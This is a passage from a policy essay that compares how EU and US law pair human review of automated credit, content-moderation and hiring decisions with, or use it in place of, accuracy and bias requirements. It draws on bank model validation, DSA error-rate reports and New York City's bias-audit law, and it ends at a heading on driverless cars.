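EU member states have had to apply the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive since 20 November 2026. If a lender's assessment of a borrower involves automated processing of personal data, the borrower can ask for human intervention. She can get an explanation, give her view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

The right arises when the assessment *involves* automated processing, whereas Article 22 covers only decisions based *solely* on it. A lender therefore can't avoid this right by having an officer sign each refusal. The directive also requires lenders to document their procedures and to base their assessments on relevant and accurate information, such as income and expenses. Like the GDPR's rule on accurate data, the information requirement mainly concerns the facts that go into an assessment. The directive sets no limit on how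 often the model's predictions may be wrong.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a conditional permission. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, was more cautious than the Commission. Its April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition and its three exceptions.

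The compromise does loosen the exception for contracts. A June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would let an automated decision count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Banks would find it easier to automate refusals and keep their human reviewers for applicants who complain.

The Council of the EU announced its agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament also has a position. Parliament's work has been slow, and *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports a pause caused by divisions within the largest political group. For now, Article 22 is unchanged.

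The June draft's recital on Article 22 would relax the rule on human involvement without requiring more accurate models in return. This is only weak evidence against the critics. If the right to a human had been holding back an accuracy standard, we might expect legislators to propose one while loosening that right, but the package is meant to reduce burdens on business.

### How banks check their models

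Bank supervisors have asked for measured performance for much longer. In the United States, the central guidance dated from 2011 until three federal agencies replaced it in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes validation as a check on whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie. It generally takes place before a bank first uses the model, and has three parts:

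- *Conceptual soundness*: experts examine the model's design, assumptions and data, and the tests its developers ran.
- *Outcomes analysis*: the bank compares the model's predictions with what happened.
- *Ongoing monitoring*: the bank checks whether the model still works as its customers, products and the economy change.

The people who challenge the model need enough expertise, independence and influence to get it changed. The guidance also covers models a bank buys from a vendor, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

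In outcomes analysis, a bank might look at 2,500 borrowers whom its model gave a 4 percent risk of default, which amounts to a prediction of 100 defaults. If the model were right and defaults were independent, there would usually be between about 80 and 120. With 135 defaults, the bank would have good reason to think the model understates risk. In practice the range has to be wider, because a recession makes many borrowers default together. The bank also needs to check whether the model ranks borrowers correctly by risk, since a model that gave everyone the average risk would predict the total well but be useless for choosing borrowers.

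The American guidance isn't binding, so it is not strictly a performance requirement. The Federal Reserve says supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, though they may act against unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from poor model management. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. They presented the revision partly as a way to reduce unnecessary burden, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

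Under the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation of 2013, a bank needs its supervisor's permission to use its own models to calculate how much capital it needs. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The rule is needed because a bank that estimates lower default risks needs less capital, which gives it a reason to underestimate them. The models must have good predictive power and no material biases, and the bank must regularly compare predicted with actual default rates. Banks without permission use standard risk weights set by law.

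Article 174 of the same regulation requires banks to complement their statistical models with human judgment and oversight, to find and limit the models' errors. Article 172 requires them to document when staff may override a rating, record each override, and analyse how the affected loans performed, including a breakdown by the person responsible for the override. A bank that follows these rules learns how good its reviewers are, so here human review and performance measurement complement each other.

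### Whose losses the tests measure

Bank supervisors want to know whether a model could cost the bank money. The Federal Reserve defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". A model can do well by that standard while treating some applicants badly, as happens if the 2,500 borrowers in the example divide like this:

| Borrowers | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
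|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 500 | 20 | 10 |
| 25 and over | 2,000 | 80 | 90 |
| Total | 2,500 | 100 | 100 |

The total is exactly right, so the bank has set aside about the right amount for losses. But the model's estimate for borrowers under 25 is twice their true risk. If it makes the same mistake nearer the bank's 8 percent cutoff, a young applicant with a true risk of 5 percent will be scored at 10 percent and refused. The bank could discover this by splitting its results by age, but the Federal Reserve's description of outcomes analysis doesn't require that. The European rule against material biases might cover the error, but a supervisor concerned with capital has little reason to look for errors that cancel out.

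The table also leaves out the applicants who suffer most from the error, those the bank refused.

Lenders lose profit when they refuse good customers, so accuracy is partly in everyone's interest. If the bank lends whenever it expects a profit, it breaks even at the 8 percent cutoff, where 92 repaid loans earn as much as 8 defaults lose. One default then costs as much as the profit on 11.5 good loans. The bank will therefore worry far more about lending to the wrong person than about refusing the right one, and a supervisor who wants the bank to stay solvent will agree. EU rules even require banks to add a margin of conservatism to their estimates. This protects the bank if its data are poor, but it would lead to more refusals if the bank used the same estimates to choose borrowers.

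Many credit decisions also fall outside bank supervision. The Austrian phone operator is not a bank, and wrongly refusing a €10 contract would not threaten its solvency. Its customer had a right to an explanation, but no bank supervisor was responsible for checking the score.

### Two separate histories, or one missing standard?

The EU restricted fully automated decisions in its Data Protection Directive of 1995, while the rules on internal ratings come from Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital that supervisors concluded in 2004. The United States has no general right to a human decision on credit, yet American supervisors also asked banks to validate their models. There is little sign that the European right weakened or delayed validation for banks, or that American supervisors asked for validation because the United States lacked such a right.

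The critics have a stronger case on applicants' rights. The EU put the right to human intervention in a binding article of the GDPR but addressed statistical quality only in a non-binding recital. It later strengthened the right to review in the Consumer Credit Directive, but again set no standard for predictive accuracy. European banks had been validating models for years by then, so legislators could have given applicants something like the right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that Huq proposes.

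But applicants in the United States are for the most part no better protected against inaccurate models, which suggests that the right to a human did not cause this gap. One exception is Regulation B, which implements the American law against discrimination in lending. Since the 1970s it has let lenders use an applicant's age as a predictive factor only in a scoring system that is "demonstrably and statistically sound" and periodically revalidated. Lenders who rely on individual judgment face tighter limits on considering age, so a law meant to protect applicants gives lenders a reason to validate. However, the rule applies only to lenders who want to use age, and it sets no minimum accuracy, so the comparison gives the critics only slight support.

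The simplest explanation is probably that lenders and bank supervisors had money at stake and knew how to test models, while privacy lawmakers were thinking about individual rights. Legislators may also have expected the AI Act to deal with accuracy. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, two months before the Consumer Credit Directive, and listed creditworthiness assessment among its high-risk uses. But the EU has since deferred the Act's high-risk duties. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that lawmakers agreed on the new timeline in May. European borrowers have therefore received a broader right to a human reviewer before any general requirement that the scoring model be accurate.

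## Content moderation: human review of removals and error rates of filters

EU legislators put human review and accuracy measurement in one statute for social media, which they did not do for credit. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, lets users challenge a removal through a complaints process that can't be fully automated, and it requires platforms to publish the error rate of their automated moderation. The two rules complement each other on paper, but a platform that must publish its error rate doesn't necessarily have to keep it below a set limit.

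### Complaints and error rates in the Digital Services Act

Users can complain to a platform that removes their post or suspends their account. Under Article 20(6), qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not make that decision "solely on the basis of automated means". The rule covers only complaints, so software can still make the initial removal without human review.

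Even for complaints, Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that the wording of the duty leaves room for staff to supervise the process at a high level without examining every case. That would make them a "switch" rather than a "gate" in Baum and Laux's terms. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a 2026 European Parliament question, asks the European Commission how it enforces the ban on fully automated decisions.

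The measurement duty is in Article 15, which requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must break these down by official language. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) provides a common template, which asks for three figures:

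- *Accuracy* is the share of all the software's decisions that were right.
- *Precision* is the share of the posts it acted against that really broke the rules.
- *Recall* is the share of rule-breaking posts that it caught, which doctors call sensitivity.

The template sets no minimum for any of them, so a platform that reports a recall of 10 percent still complies. Platforms also choose their own test posts and who judges the right answers, as long as they describe their method. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, had criticised the DSA for leaving both choices open, and the template still leaves them to the platforms. They also warned that plain accuracy misleads when violations are rare. If one post in a hundred breaks the rules, software that never removes anything is 99 percent accurate. Precision and recall solve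 this problem.

Very large platforms must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to free expression, so the Commission could demand a better filter on those grounds. However, the law sets no error rate for the Commission to compare the filter with.

The right to complain may have made legislators more comfortable without a maximum error rate, but there are other explanations for its absence. A limit on wrongful removals alone would give platforms a reason to leave harmful posts up, so legislators would have needed a second limit on missed violations. They would also have needed an agreed way to decide whether posts in 24 languages break the rules.

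### Terrorist content: accuracy through people

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021), on terrorist content online, links human review to accuracy more directly. If a national authority decides that a hosting service is exposed to terrorist content, for example because the service has received two or more removal orders in 12 months, the service must take specific measures against that content. The service chooses the measures, but if it uses automated tools, it must provide safeguards, particularly human oversight and verification, to ensure accuracy and avoid removing lawful material.

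This comes close to an offset. The regulation calls for accuracy but names human verification as the main way to achieve it, and it sets no error rate for the tools. A service whose filter is usually wrong could argue that it complies because its staff catch the mistakes, but the regulation doesn't require anyone to test by experiment how many they catch.

The critics can't show from the regulation's text that a stricter rule would otherwise have existed. According to eucrim, a journal of European criminal law, services don't have to use automated tools, and those that do must report publicly on how the tools work. The annual reports must also cover erroneous removals. So the regulation requires some measurement alongside human verification, but again sets no standard to meet.

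### Poland's case against upload filters

The EU's 2019 copyright directive led to a dispute over whether later human review can justify using an inaccurate filter. Article 17 makes platforms liable when users upload protected works without permission. To avoid liability, a platform must try to get a licence and make "best efforts" to keep out works that copyright holders have identified. Users can complain about wrongful blocking, and a person must review the complaint.

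Poland asked the CJEU to annul the filtering obligations. It argued that platforms would have to check every upload in advance, that only software could do this, and that software would block lawful material before anybody saw it. Copyright law allows quotation, criticism and parody, but when a filter matches a clip to a film, the match doesn't show whether the clip is part of a parody.

The CJEU accepted much of this in *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022). It found that platforms would need automatic filters in practice, and noted that nobody at the hearing could name an alternative. The filtering obligation therefore limited freedom of expression, and the legislature was responsible for that limit. The Court then asked whether the directive contained enough safeguards, which it considered especially important when the interference is automated.

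France and Spain held that a platform could block every upload that matched a protected work, and that users with a lawful reason for the match could then complain and have their uploads restored. Poland read the directive the same way but concluded that it was therefore invalid. Under this reading, platforms would have relied on human review, rather than on a better filter, to tell a parody from a pirated copy.

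The Parliament, the Council and the Commission disagreed. They argued that platforms had to respect lawful uses when they filtered, and that complaints were a final safeguard for the mistakes that remained. The Court's Advocate General, who gives the judges an independent opinion before they decide, supported this view for several reasons:

- Many users would never complain, partly because they don't know enough copyright law to judge whether they are in the right.
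- Online material about current events can lose its audience within days, so restoring it later doesn't undo the harm.
- In earlier cases the Court had rejected indiscriminate filters without even mentioning whether users could appeal.

The Court dismissed Poland's action, but only after reading the directive in the stricter way. It noted that platforms owe copyright holders their "best efforts", but that under Article 17(7) they must ensure that cooperating with copyright holders doesn't make lawful content unavailable. Citing its 2012 judgment in *SABAM*, it repeated that a filter that might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression. Platforms also can't be required to block material if they would need an independent legal assessment to know it was unlawful. The Court treated human review of complaints as an additional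 safeguard for cases where a platform blocks lawful content despite these limits.

The Court thus rejected a substitution that two governments had proposed. The requirement for the filter dates from 2012 and still applied after a right to human review was introduced in 2019.

The drafting history also counts against displacement. According to the Advocate General, the Commission's original proposal had a complaint mechanism but no provision on lawful uses. Amendments in the Parliament and the Council then added lawful uses as something the complaint mechanism was meant to enable. After the Parliament rejected the text in July 2018, later versions protected lawful uses separately from the complaint mechanism. Legislators thus added a requirement on the filter when human review was already in the draft.

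This demand is imprecise, however, because the Court didn't specify how often a filter may be wrong and still distinguish "adequately", or who should test it and how. The Court also didn't examine any filter in use. The Advocate General had gone a little further, though he gave no figures either. He thought that a negligible number of wrongful blocks was acceptable, that the error rate should be "as low as possible", and that platforms should not use a filter where current technology would produce a significant error rate. He also suggested thresholds, set under the supervision of public authorities, for how closely an upload must match a protected work before software may block it automatically.

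EDRi's *What happens next with upload filters in the EU* reports that some legal experts doubt filters can meet the ideal the Court prescribed. If they can't, the ruling should lead platforms to block only obvious copies. But without an agreed test, a user who thinks a filter is too crude has to prove it in court, and would probably need data that only the platform holds.

### YouTube with fewer reviewers

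In March 2020 YouTube sent many of its moderators home because of the pandemic. Normally, software flags a video and a person then reviews it. Reviewers clear millions of flagged videos each quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020).

With fewer reviewers, YouTube let its software remove more videos without human review rather than limit removals to what the remaining staff could check. It knew that this would take down some videos that broke no rules. For violent extremism and child safety, it deliberately accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

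The table combines removal figures from Tubefilter (2020) with appeal figures from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The first quarter's reinstatements and the last two rows are calculated from the other numbers.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
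| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

In September YouTube brought more reviewers back. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that reducing human oversight had led to a jump in removals, and that a significant proportion of the removed videos broke no rules. The blog post *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020) quotes the newspaper's report.

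The episode suggests that the reviewers had been making up for an imprecise filter. A filter can use broad criteria if a person checks the videos it flags, but if it removes videos by itself, the same criteria will take down a lot of lawful material. Still, the episode doesn't isolate the effect of losing reviewers, because YouTube changed the filter's settings at the same time and the pandemic may have changed what people uploaded. A filter set to remove videos less readily would have made fewer wrongful removals but left more harmful videos online.

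The YouTube case also provides little evidence about sign-off rules, because YouTube used reviewers by choice. No law required it to restore them or limited its error rate while they were away. Its interest in keeping its creators seems to have been enough reason to bring the reviewers back.

The share of removals that users appealed hardly changed, even though the removals had become much less reliable, judging by the appeals that succeeded. The drop in quality was therefore not visible from the appeal rate alone. Creators may have had less reason to appeal because YouTube had mostly stopped issuing strikes, the penalties that can lead to a channel's removal, for videos that no person had reviewed.

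### Error rates from eight platforms

The first reports to use the Commission's template appeared in early 2026 and covered the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the reports from the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. The platforms' overall figures for automated moderation are hard to interpret, even though they look precise.

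A simple calculation helps to show why. If a share *v* of the tested posts broke the rules, and the software had accuracy *a*, precision *p* and recall *r*, then

v × [(1 − r) + r(1 − p)/p] = 1 − a

The first term in the brackets covers violations the software missed, and the second covers lawful posts it wrongly acted against. Together they account for all its errors. Each platform reported *a*, *p* and *r*, so the equation gives the share of violations among the posts the platform tested, provided that all three figures describe the same posts. The last column of the table shows this share, which is approximate because some platforms rounded heavily.

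| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (without ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 2% or less |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 75% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

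The platforms can't have measured the same thing. TikTok's figures make sense only if nearly every post it tested broke the rules, perhaps because it tested posts its software had already flagged. In that case, its high recall leaves out violations the software never flagged. YouTube's figures fit a much more ordinary mix of posts. Snapchat's figures can't all describe one set of decisions, because software with the precision and recall Snapchat reported would be at least 89 percent accurate. Snapchat may have averaged results from several systems or countries.

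At YouTube's recall, the software would have caught 16 of the roughly 10,800 rule-breaking posts in every million. Its accuracy of 98.9 percent is almost exactly what it would have achieved by removing nothing. Such a low recall is hard to reconcile with YouTube's usual reliance on automation. In the second quarter of 2020, software was the first to detect 95 percent of the videos that YouTube removed, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). Perhaps the recall figure counts only removals that no person confirmed.

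Users therefore can't conclude from the platforms' error rates that TikTok's filter is better than Facebook's. Comparing languages is also hard. Trujillo and colleagues found that Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke their results down by country rather than by language, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and X covered only seven languages.

The platforms' basic counts often disagree too. The DSA requires platforms to send a record of each moderation decision to a public database. Excluding actions on ads, YouTube reported about 30 million removals and other actions taken on its own initiative under its own rules, but the database held only 170,000 such actions. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but labeled none of their decisions in the database as fully automated.

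The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) gives the volume of moderation decisions, not their accuracy, as its example of what people can now easily compare. The common format is still an improvement because it lets outsiders find contradictions like these at scale, and the Commission could use them to tighten the instructions.

### What a reversal rate measures

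The template also requires platforms to count how many complaints led them to uphold or reverse a decision, so human review under the DSA produces more evidence about the software than it would under a plain sign-off rule. In complaint data for the second half of 2025, Maynard found that very large services reversed 39.1 percent of the decisions for which they reported an outcome. Google Search logged 17.8 million complaints but didn't report how they ended. Users can also turn to independent dispute bodies, which overturned platforms' decisions in 52 percent of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*.

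These percentages cover only decisions that somebody contested, which are probably worse than average, and people made some of those decisions, so none of the percentages is a filter's error rate. Half of the appeals to YouTube succeeded in the second quarter of 2020, but users appealed fewer than 3 percent of removals. YouTube was wrong about 1.4 percent of the time if every removal that nobody appealed was correct, and half the time, or on 5.7 million videos, if those removals were as bad as the appealed ones. The true rate must lie between the two, but the appeals can't show where. The Advocate General distrusted complaints as a safeguard because people don't know their rights or their posts go stale, and for the same reasons complaints are a doubtful measure of error.

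Reversals depend on the reviewer as well. As with loan officers, a low reversal rate could mean that the filter is good or that the staff approve whatever it does, and some reversals may be mistakes. A platform could lower its reversal rate without changing the filter by telling its staff to be stricter with complaints.

Complaints are also weak evidence about harmful posts that stay online. Users can complain when a platform rejects their report of illegal content, but posts that nobody notices or reports lead to no complaints.

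Human reviewers could produce much better figures if platforms gave them a random sample of decisions to check, without showing them what the software had decided. If reviewers checked 2,000 removals and found 10 percent to be wrong, the margin of error would be about 1.3 percentage points either way. Measuring recall would take more work because, at YouTube's implied rate of violations, 2,000 random posts would include only about 20 that broke the rules. The Commission's template requires platforms to explain how they calculated their figures, but it doesn't require a random sample for either measure.

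## Hiring tools: human involvement as a way out of bias audits

New York City's law on hiring software, like the DSA, makes companies publish figures about their software without setting a standard for those figures. But the city's law, unlike the DSA, lets an employer skip the figures if a recruiter keeps enough say over the decision.

### What a bias audit measures

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* regulates "automated employment decision tools", such as software that scores CVs or recommends whom to interview. An employer may not use such a tool to screen applicants, or employees seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The employer must also tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection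 process, if there is one, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

If a tool selects who moves forward, the auditor calculates each group's *selection rate*, the share of its applicants who move forward. The group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply, and 80 men and 45 women move forward. The selection rates are 40 and 30 percent, so the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. If a tool scores applicants instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor makes these comparisons by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

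Under the "four-fifths rule", American federal agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice harms a group. This is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination, and Local Law 144 doesn't adopt it or any other minimum. The city illustrates its own rule with an invented tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In that example, 75 percent of Hispanic men and 25 percent of Asian women score above the median, so the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer could publish that result and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though it might well be breaking anti-discrimination laws.

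The audit doesn't measure whether the tool finds good employees either. Software that picked applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1 if enough people applied. So the audit is at best a weak performance requirement. The city can fine an employer for failing to measure bias, but not for a bad result.

Even the measurement can mislead, because the auditor leaves out applicants whose sex or race is unknown. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women move forward, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.84. If the tool also rejected 20 women who didn't state their sex, the true ratio would be 0.70. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 published audits and found that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8.

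### How a recruiter takes a tool out of scope

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The department's rule says that an employer uses a tool in this way if it does any of the following:

1. It relies on the tool's output alone.
2. It gives the output more weight than any other single criterion.
3. It uses the output to overrule conclusions based on other factors, including a person's judgment.

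Employers apply this test themselves. In *New York City Issues Final Rule on AI Bias Law* (2023), the law firm Morgan Lewis advises employers to work out whether the law covers a tool before deciding how to have it audited.

An employer might use software to score each applicant out of 10 and have a recruiter score the applicant's interview and experience. The software's score might count for 30 percent of the total and the recruiter's two scores for 35 percent each.

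| | Software (30%) | Interview (35%) | Experience (35%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7.6 |
| Second applicant | 3 | 8 | 8 | 6.5 |

The employer can argue that it doesn't need an audit, because the software's score has less weight than either of the other two criteria. Yet the recruiter rated the second applicant higher on both of those criteria, and the first applicant got the job because of the software's score. The city could reply that the employer used the score to overrule the recruiter, but it would first have to find out how the employer combines the scores. Software could even count for half of the decision without meeting the second test, provided the recruiter's rating counted for the other half.

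A recruiter's discretion at the end of the process doesn't always exempt an employer from the audit. Under the city's guidance, the law applies to screening at any stage. If the software rejects the bottom half of applicants before a recruiter sees them, the employer is relying on it alone at that stage, even if the recruiter interviews the rest carefully.

The department's first draft, from September 2022, also covered output that an employer used to "modify" conclusions, so a score that merely changed a recruiter's mind might have brought the tool within the law. The final rule mentions only overruling conclusions. The department said it had changed the definition after public comments "to ensure greater focus". Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research that found industry lobbying had shaped the definition.

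The exemption is reasonable in that it encourages employers to rely less on unaudited software. But it rests on the assumption that a tool given less weight does little harm. The European Commission's experiment showed that a discriminatory model can shift professionals' choices even when they ignore much of its advice. The exemption also applies whether or not the recruiter has any training or ever disagrees with the software.

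### Looking for audits at 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested how easily job seekers could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and LinkedIn and Indeed pages of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The researchers checked the findings and emailed employers to ask whether the students had missed anything.

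The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. The students may have missed some notices because employers can send them by email and the students didn't apply for jobs.

Wright and colleagues don't conclude that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit might not use such software, or might have decided that its recruiters' discretion puts the software out of scope. It might also be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or hiding a bad result. Some audits may be hard to find. The researchers call this situation *null compliance*, because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

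Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Employers with no hiring software would give that answer, as would those whose recruiters use it at their discretion, so the count doesn't show how many relied on the exemption. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply with the law. Another published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

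The published results were suspiciously good. Only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the results.

Audits remained scarce after the law's first months. Gerchick and colleagues searched until November 2024 and found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. More than 98 percent of those companies use software to manage applications, according to an industry report, but not all of that software scores or ranks people.

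### Two years of weak enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75 percent of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to its hotline never reached the department.

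The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, including some that involved doubts about the auditors' independence and the data they used. All 32 companies had published an audit, so reviewing them could not have caught an employer that published nothing.

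The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It also declined to study why it received so few complaints.

Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The department also has more money, more staff and a new research division for complex investigations. The law firm lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools.

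### Why so many audits are missing

The exemption probably explains some of the missing audits, but not all of them. The employers who paid for an audit of a covered tool and kept it private were not relying on a recruiter's discretion to exempt them. The exemption also doesn't explain most of the problems the Comptroller found at companies that had already published audits.

Fear of liability explains the withheld audits better. A published ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected applicant sue, or prompt a federal investigation. Wright and colleagues calculate that breaking Local Law 144 could cost an employer at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost much more. Even that fine was unlikely, because the city barely looked for employers that hadn't published audits. An employer with a bad result therefore had a strong reason not to publish it, whether or not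 the law covered its tool.

Cost is harder to assess. Employers who use the same product can share an audit if they contribute their own data, and an employer using a product for the first time can rely on an audit of other employers' data. These options should make compliance cheaper, but a small employer might still find it expensive to collect the data and hire an auditor.

Nobody can calculate from the published audits how much each of these causes contributes, because an employer with no software looks the same as one that is exempt or hiding a bad result. The causes also reinforce each other. The exemption makes enforcement harder, since an inspector has to learn how recruiters use a score before knowing whether the law applies. When enforcement is weak, nobody checks an employer's claim to be exempt.

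The department could learn much more by questioning a random sample of employers that have published no audit. If most of those with scoring software could show that recruiters gave the scores little weight, the exemption would be the main explanation. If many couldn't, and published audits soon after the department contacted them, weak enforcement would be the better explanation.

Wright and colleagues would define the law's scope by what the software does. Any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking would need an audit, no matter how the employer says it uses the result. An inspector could tell from the product alone whether the law covers it. But employers would still have a reason to hide bad results, so the change would probably have to come with better enforcement.

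### A stricter test of human involvement in California

California's privacy regulations use a different test. According to the CPPA, the state's privacy agency, they apply when a business uses software and personal data to "replace human decisionmaking" or "substantially replace" it. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* explains that "substantially replace" means using the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

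A recruiter who signs every rejection without reading it would fail California's test, much as a "token gesture" fails under European guidance on Article 22 of the GDPR. But a recruiter who studies each file could pass even if they follow the software every time. How much weight the score carries is central in New York, but it doesn't matter in California if the recruiter reviews each file properly.

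The agency's board approved the regulations on 24 July 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that already use covered technology for significant decisions, including hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules for that technology.

As in New York, an earlier draft covered more. The CPPA had proposed to include technology that "substantially facilitate[s]" human decisions, which could have covered a tool that ranks applicants for a recruiter. National Law Review points out that under the final text, a business with enough human involvement can avoid the duties, which include explaining how the technology contributed to a decision and, in some contexts, letting people opt out. Neither duty is a test of accuracy or bias, so applicants mainly lose information and choice when a business is exempt.

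### Colorado's repeal

Colorado passed a more ambitious law in May 2024. Its AI Act would have required companies that use AI for important decisions, including hiring, to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The legislature postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement in April 2026 during a lawsuit. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, so the original act never took effect.

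The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The law focuses instead on notices, records and, in some cases, a right to have a person reconsider an unfavourable decision. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says the law covers automated tools that "materially influence" a decision and applies from 1 January 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

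| | The law covers a tool if | The tool is out of scope if |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | The employer relies on it alone, gives it the most weight or lets it overrule other conclusions | Another factor counts at least as much and the tool doesn't overrule people |
| California | It replaces human decisions, or the business decides without human involvement | A reviewer understands the output, analyses it with other information and can change the decision |
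| Colorado, from 2027 | It materially influences the decision | Its influence on the decision is not material |

A recruiter's signature helps employers least under Colorado's test, because software can materially influence a decision that a person makes. How much influence counts as material may depend on rules the state's attorney general must write before the law takes effect, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. EPIC, a privacy group, also objects that the law exempts many industries likely to use such tools.

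Colorado's 2024 act included both a duty to prevent discrimination and a right to human review on appeal where technically feasible. Legislators later removed the duty and kept a right to human review. Because that right already existed, it can't by itself explain why they removed the duty, so Colorado isn't a clear case of substitution. Opposition from industry, the lawsuit and pressure from the Trump administration against state AI laws are more obvious reasons. Human review may have made the removal easier to defend, but the sequence of events doesn't show that it did.

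The drafts from New York and California are better evidence for the critics. In both places, officials proposed to cover more of the tools that assist a human, then narrowed the text after public comments. New York's change let some employers avoid an audit that the first draft would probably have required. The same lobbying might otherwise have produced a different exemption, such as one for small companies, but officials chose one based on human discretion.

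## Driverless cars and prescription renewals: human supervision as a temporary stage

Hiring software in New York City can avoid the audit rule for as long as recruiters have enough say over the result. Other regulators use human supervision as a probation period, during which a person watches the system while it builds up a record. The regulator then uses that record to decide whether supervision can end.

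### California's permits

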